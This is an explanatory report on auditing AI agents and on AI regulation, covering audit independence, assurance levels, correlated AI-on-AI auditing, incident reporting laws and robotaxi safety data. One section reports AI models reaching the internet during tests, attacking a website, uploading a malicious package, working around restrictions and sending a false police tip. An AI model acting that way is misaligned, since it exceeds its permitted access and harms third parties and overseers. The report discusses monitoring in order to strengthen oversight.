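Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The researchers also found this difference when they compared the same auditor's work under both systems, so it came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants in the reformed system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

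The retailer could copy this arrangement in its contract. The retailer and vendor would agree on a list of six qualified firms, roll a die to pick one, and put a fixed fee in escrow before the work starts. A second firm would regrade 20% of the runs. The escrow guards against influence from the retailer as well as the vendor, because a retailer that wants a discount has a reason to hire an auditor who finds too many failures.

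The trial's findings only partly apply to AI vendors. The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. The regulator could also make the plants accept the new system, while a vendor with plenty of other customers can refuse.

The biggest difference is how common the failures are. With more than half of Gujarat's plants over the limit, a dishonest auditor had to falsify many readings, and rechecking one in five would soon expose it. A refund agent that fails in 1 run in 1,000 will produce about three failures in a sample of 3,000. An auditor who hides all three has a 51% chance of escaping a 20% recheck (0.8^3). The retailer can improve its odds of catching the auditor by adding to the sample 20 wrong refunds that it found itself and kept secret. An auditor who passes half of all failures would have about a 1 in a million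 chance of flagging all 20.

### Four levels of assurance

An independent auditor may still see only what the vendor chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are designed for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can establish | Status |
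|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken on trust | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
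| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find honest mistakes, weak procedures and claims that the company's own documents contradict, but it is unlikely to catch a company that deliberately falsifies what it gives the auditor. By this standard, audits that can rule out deception are not yet available for frontier developers.

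The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organizations that stand to gain from more auditing, including AIUC and the evaluator METR. The levels are still useful because they require an auditor to disclose what it accepted without verifying.

Much of the proposed access makes little sense for an ordinary agent vendor. Auditors of a frontier developer might examine how it trains models and allocates its computing power, but the refund agent's vendor rents its model and couldn't show how the host trained it. The retailer does have its own record of the outcome, which auditors of frontier developers usually lack. Its payment ledger exposed the 300 missing runs without anyone looking inside the vendor. The ledger can't expose every lie, though, because it wouldn't show that people abroad had approved the refunds.

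Other parts of the proposal fit any vendor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, to choose their own measures rather than check the ones the company prefers, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An auditor of the refund agent could base the expiry terms on the contract's list of changes that void earlier evidence.

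### Grading independence on three scales

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that auditing AI agents requires a broader test of independence than the yes-or-no question about people and money that accountants use, because an auditor with no financial ties may use the same model as the agent or depend on logs that the vendor can edit. The paper grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

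| Scale | Grade 0 | Grades 1 and 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The vendor reviews itself | 1: another team under the same management. 2: a separate firm that the vendor pays | Someone other than the vendor appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
| What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | The same model | Progressively fewer shared models, tools and filters | The check uses no trained model, as when a person redoes it |
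| Who could have altered the evidence | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | 1: the vendor, which controls the logs. 2: nobody, once an outsider holds the log's hash | Nobody, even before that, because protected hardware produced the record |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the vendor pays an accounting firm (grade 2) whose staff recalculate refunds by hand (grade 3) from the vendor's ordinary logs (grade 1). The audit gets a 1, and hiring a more prestigious firm wouldn't raise it unless the logs also improved. The retailer should ask for all three grades, since the overall grade doesn't show which part needs fixing.

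A high grade also doesn't mean the records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses but had to exclude 82 because the recordings might be partial. In 74 of those cases, the software stopped at its size limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a record is valid, but it covers only the part the software read. They therefore want every important record to state whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For refunds, this would expose a log that stops after the first 50 messages of a long conversation.

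### One AI auditing another of the same family

A vendor may offer to have a second AI check the refund agent's work. This is cheap and can cover every run, but if both models come from the same family, they tend to make the same mistakes. A message that tricks the agent into paying a refund may also trick its auditor into approving it.

If the agent and the auditor each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly their misses are correlated (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then:

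chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each miss a fault 20% of the time (p = 20%), both miss it 4% of the time when their errors are independent, and 12% of the time when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. At ρ = 1, both miss it 20% of the time, so using one to audit the other catches no additional faults.

Adding more auditors doesn't solve the problem, because correlated verdicts add less information than independent ones, just as several conversations from one customer do. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a panel of nine models is worth 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most 2. Switching brands may also help less than hoped. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model judges from seven families were worth roughly two independent votes.

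They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from an experiment. They assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The auditor then catches at most 10% of the faults the agent missed, and 60% of 10% is 6%. If the shared portion were 50%, the same arithmetic would give about 30%. They also calculate that, whatever the two values were, such an audit would find nothing in half of the fault classes they considered.

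An AI can find some faults when it audits another model from its own family, and those faults are worth investigating. A clean verdict is weak evidence that a run has no faults, so people still need to check a random sample of the runs that the auditing model passed.

### METR's access to frontier developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is an example of how much an outside assessor's access can vary within a year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before answering.

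A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much less information because it relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The reviewers disclose all of this at the top, so readers can tell that they were judging Anthropic's reasoning and not its systems. The retailer should expect any auditor of the refund agent to make the same disclosures.

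Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

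METR has also proposed a way to better inform the public about loss-of-control risks, meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Access to a company's incident records isn't enough for this, because they contain only what somebody noticed. An assessor also has to estimate how far the records understate the risk.

The retailer faces a small version of this problem and can use a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the vendor's monitoring finds 60 wrong refunds in March, and the retailer's separate check finds 50, of which 20 are also on the vendor's list. The vendor therefore found 40% of the wrong refunds that the retailer found. If the vendor also found 40% of all wrong refunds, there were 60 / 0.4 = 150, and 60 of them are on neither list. The estimate is too low if both checks tend to catch the same obvious errors, which is likely if they use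 related models.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last objection seems the strongest, because disclosure helps readers allow for social ties but doesn't protect an assessor that loses access when it finds something embarrassing. Critics with other politics distrust evaluators too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some of them for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

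AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions that would address some of these complaints. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and companies should bring in several organizations and let them reveal where they disagree. The refund agent's vendor could easily meet the conditions on ownership and payment.

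### Cost, confidentiality and the shortage of auditors

Vendors have three reasonable objections to deeper audits, and the first is cost. Grading 3,000 runs takes about 500 hours and rechecking 20% of them takes another 100. At $100 an hour, the audit costs $60,000, a little under half of the agent's possible monthly bill of $138,600. A retailer with 5,000 conversations a month could not justify that expense. Small buyers of the same agent could share one audit of its common parts, such as the payment tool and the model, and each use a few hundred runs to test how the agent applies their own returns policy.

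Confidentiality is a fair reason to limit who sees the evidence. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, and that outside evaluators can examine it instead. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's fraud rules. But the terms of the audit shouldn't be secret. METR's report on the pilot states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor of the refund agent can make a similar statement without revealing secrets, and the retailer should worry if the vendor won't allow it.

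Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to relying on trusted insiders. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" loss-of-control risk, because there are no settled methods and companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't help develop better methods. This objection is serious for frontier audits but matters much less for audits of refunds, where the contract defines a wrong refund and the ledger shows who got paid.

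The shortage of auditors is also worse at the frontier. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Demand for frontier audits could easily exceed the supply of good ones, as critics say has happened in the market for quick SOC 2 reports. A refund audit, by contrast, needs somebody who can draw a random sample, read a returns policy and match payments to orders. Many accounting firms can already do that, and would need outside help mainly with the agent's logs and the technical checks on its model.

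## What regulators can require and learn

The retailer's auditor can examine the vendor's systems only if the contract allows it. A regulator with the right legal power doesn't need the vendor's consent and can collect evidence from many companies at once. But most of the relevant laws cover sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, cars, or the few companies that train the most capable models. Only the last law in this table applies to an ordinary refund agent's vendor.

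| Power | Law | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Require incident reports | EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The same dates |
| | California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Since January 2026 |
| | New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027 |
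| | US federal order on crash reports | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Since 2021 |
| Require audits | Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From 2028 |
| Inspect or test | EU AI Act | High-risk systems | The same dates as for records |
| Punish false claims | FTC Act | Nearly every business that sells in the US | Now |

### Records and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring a person's credit, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. An agent that decides refunds is normally not high-risk, but one that decides which customers may pay in installments might be, because it assesses their creditworthiness.

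A high-risk system must automatically log events that help people trace risks and monitor its operation. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the authorities can demand them. The provider must also have a written plan for post-market monitoring and follow it, collecting and analyzing data on how the system performs throughout its life.

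These duties are looser than those in the retailer's contract. The Act requires logs detailed enough to suit the system's purpose, so a compliant log could still omit a field that an auditor needs. A monthly sampling audit would be a good way to do post-market monitoring, but the Act sets no sample size or maximum failure rate.

High-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so European regulators may wait years for logs from some of the agents now in use.

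### Who has to report incidents

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 if somebody died and 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

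California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

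New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours to report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires safety frameworks and, from 2028, annual audits.

These three state laws cover large frontier developers but not most agent vendors, although a few of California's duties extend to smaller companies that train frontier models. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so none of the three laws applies to it. They may well apply to the model's developer, but the developer wouldn't have to report an update that caused 400 wrong refunds a month, because that falls far short of a critical safety incident.

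### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how hard they can be to notice, even for a company that looks for them.

In September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found that four models had reached the open internet during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install in their own software. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

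On October 9, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

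In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police had the tip, but a false tip from a model can look just like one from a person. Anthropic had the transcript that connected the tip to Claude and showed what Claude had been trying to do. An outsider also couldn't have known how many similar runs ended harmlessly, which is needed to calculate how often such runs cause harm. The police record of the tip could have helped Anthropic find the run sooner, if either side had known to ask.

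SB 53, as enacted, probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of this. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around controls counts only if the model does it outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The public therefore knows about the police tip mainly because Anthropic looked for such cases and chose to publish them. Other companies' models may have done similar things even if those companies have reported nothing.

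### Crash reports and Waymo's 82%

The most developed evidence of how an AI system behaves in production comes from driverless cars. Crashes often leave records that the company doesn't control, such as police reports and insurance claims, and US regulators have for years required companies to report crashes.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its order on crash reports in 2021 and amended it in 2025. It covers crashes in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report the more serious ones, including those in which somebody died or went to the hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

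NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed. California keeps SB 53 incident reports out of its public records and will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027.

Regulators can't calculate a crash rate from crash reports alone, because companies don't have to include the miles they drove. By its own published comparison, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

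Waymo did that analysis, and the result depends partly on what "comparable" means. For every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 18. Several choices could move the 100:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't call the police. In its published method, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for a government estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be 68 and the reduction about 74%.
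- **Which drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. If sober and attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 64%.
- **Which roads.** City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways. Comparing Waymo's mostly urban driving with all US driving would be unfair to Waymo, so its researchers use human crashes from the same cities and similar roads.

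The first correction seems justified, since the two sides report under different rules. Which drivers to use as the benchmark depends on the question. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they replace, including drunk ones. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs the stricter benchmark. Waymo's cars still do much better than human drivers on either benchmark.

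Outsiders can check much of the crash count against NHTSA's public reports, but they depend on Waymo for most of the mileage data. Insurance claims provide a second comparison. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the benchmark for human-driven cars. Swiss Re drew that benchmark from its own claims data, but the study wasn't fully independent because Waymo took part.

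Even 270 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. US driving results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over that distance.

### What the freeway incidents add

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

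If Waymo is right that there were no collisions, these incidents wouldn't be reflected in the 82% figure or in NHTSA's crash reports. They still matter, because a car that drives into a closed road avoids a collision only by luck, and workers may be standing there.

The average also gives little weight to freeways. Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of its miles come from city streets. Suppose freeways made up 2% of the miles and Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers there, but 82% safer everywhere else. The overall reduction would still be 80%.

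Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in how it reads a road closure can affect every car that reaches the closure. One human driver's confusion is weak evidence about how the next driver will do. Like the cars, the refund agent can repeat a fault, and if it misreads a holiday rule, it does so with every customer. A regulator therefore needs reports of alarming events that caused no harm, as well as the average. The retailer should likewise require reports of near misses, such as a $2,000 refund to the wrong card that the payment system happened to reject.

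### How companies can game incident reports

The easiest way for a vendor to report few incidents is to define them narrowly, for example by counting only "confirmed security events" and classing everything else as user error or a test anomaly. The retailer or a regulator should suspect this if customers' complaints and disputed payments rise while reported incidents don't, or if many events fall just below the reporting threshold. A better definition uses effects that someone other than the vendor records. For the refund agent, an incident could be "any payment over $500 to a card the customer didn't use", which is hard to dispute because it can be checked against the payment ledger.

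A report can also meet the legal deadline long after the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that takes 60 days to notice one can legally report it on day 75. Every report should give the date of the event, the date somebody first noticed it and the date of the report. A long gap between the event and its discovery suggests weak monitoring. If the vendor's staff discussed the event weeks before the official discovery date, the vendor has delayed the report.

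Regulators should ask for the underlying record of any serious incident as well as the company's summary, because even a prompt report can omit the worst part. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The car's video showed the dragging, but Cruise's report to NHTSA omitted it. In 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

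Weak detection is the hardest problem because even an honest company may underreport incidents that it fails to detect. Suppose two agent vendors each have 20 serious incidents a year. One detects 90% of them and reports 18, while the other detects 10% and reports 2. If the regulator looks only at the reports, the second vendor appears nine times safer, and the first has a reason to cut its monitoring budget.

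If a vendor reports a few disasters but almost no minor incidents, its detection may be weak, since minor incidents are usually more common. Detection may also be weak if outsiders discover most of the vendor's incidents. The regulator can ask what share of runs the vendor monitors and test the monitoring by planting known failures. The retailer can do both, and can also compare the vendor's incident list with its own list of complaints to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. None of the three state laws sets a minimum detection rate.

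### Required audits in the states

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The group, which describes the law favorably, offered input on the bill. The audits cover how a developer manages catastrophic risks, not how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes for customers.

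Other states are working on rules for who may do such audits. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for the audits, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. Depending on how the state defines "AI audit", a firm that grades refund runs for a California retailer may have to register. Virginia's HB 797 directs a commission to study a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

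### The White House accord

At the federal level, audits are a voluntary commitment. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

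1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
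4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that fixes happen.

The first layer includes deployment, so these audits could in principle examine behavior in actual use. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

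In December the companies added dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by December 31, 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

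The accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now judging, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and outside checks on the auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors.

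Both firms stand to gain, since stricter rules could shut out cheaper competitors, and Desai's company sells the kind of assessment the article recommends. But the gap is clear from the accord's wording. A company could satisfy the accord with an audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels proposed for frontier developers. At that level, the auditor relies mostly on information from the company.

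### Inspection and testing

European authorities will be able to inspect a high-risk system's documentation, the data its provider used to train and test it, and, as a last resort, its source code. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that the refund agent's vendor rents, and has been able to enforce the Act's rules for them since August 2026.

EU consumer authorities already have a power better suited to checking a refund agent. Under a 2017 regulation on cross-border consumer protection, they can make test purchases, using a cover identity if necessary. An authority investigating wrong refusals could buy 300 lamps, return them, and see who gets the money back, without needing the vendor's logs.

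The US government tests frontier models mostly by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House was withholding its framework for pre-release vetting from the public, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but this framework is secret from buyers who might rely on the results, not from the companies being tested.

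Tests before release also leave out the retailer's instructions, tools and customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment is hard partly because it is difficult to predict how people will use a system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, but it isn't law. In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

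### Penalties for false claims

The FTC and state attorneys general can already act against the refund agent's vendor for false claims, as the Air AI, Workado and Pieces Technologies cases suggest. They can also demand the evidence behind a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000".

The newer laws also punish false statements to the public or to regulators. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, a company that misleads authorities can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A $1 million fine is minor for a developer with billions in revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more.

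Private lawsuits can uncover evidence that no regulator has demanded. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated California's computer fraud law, and that the system's autonomy doesn't free OpenAI from liability. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce its internal records. The retailer could do the same in a dispute over wrong refunds, but it would get the evidence long after it had paid them.
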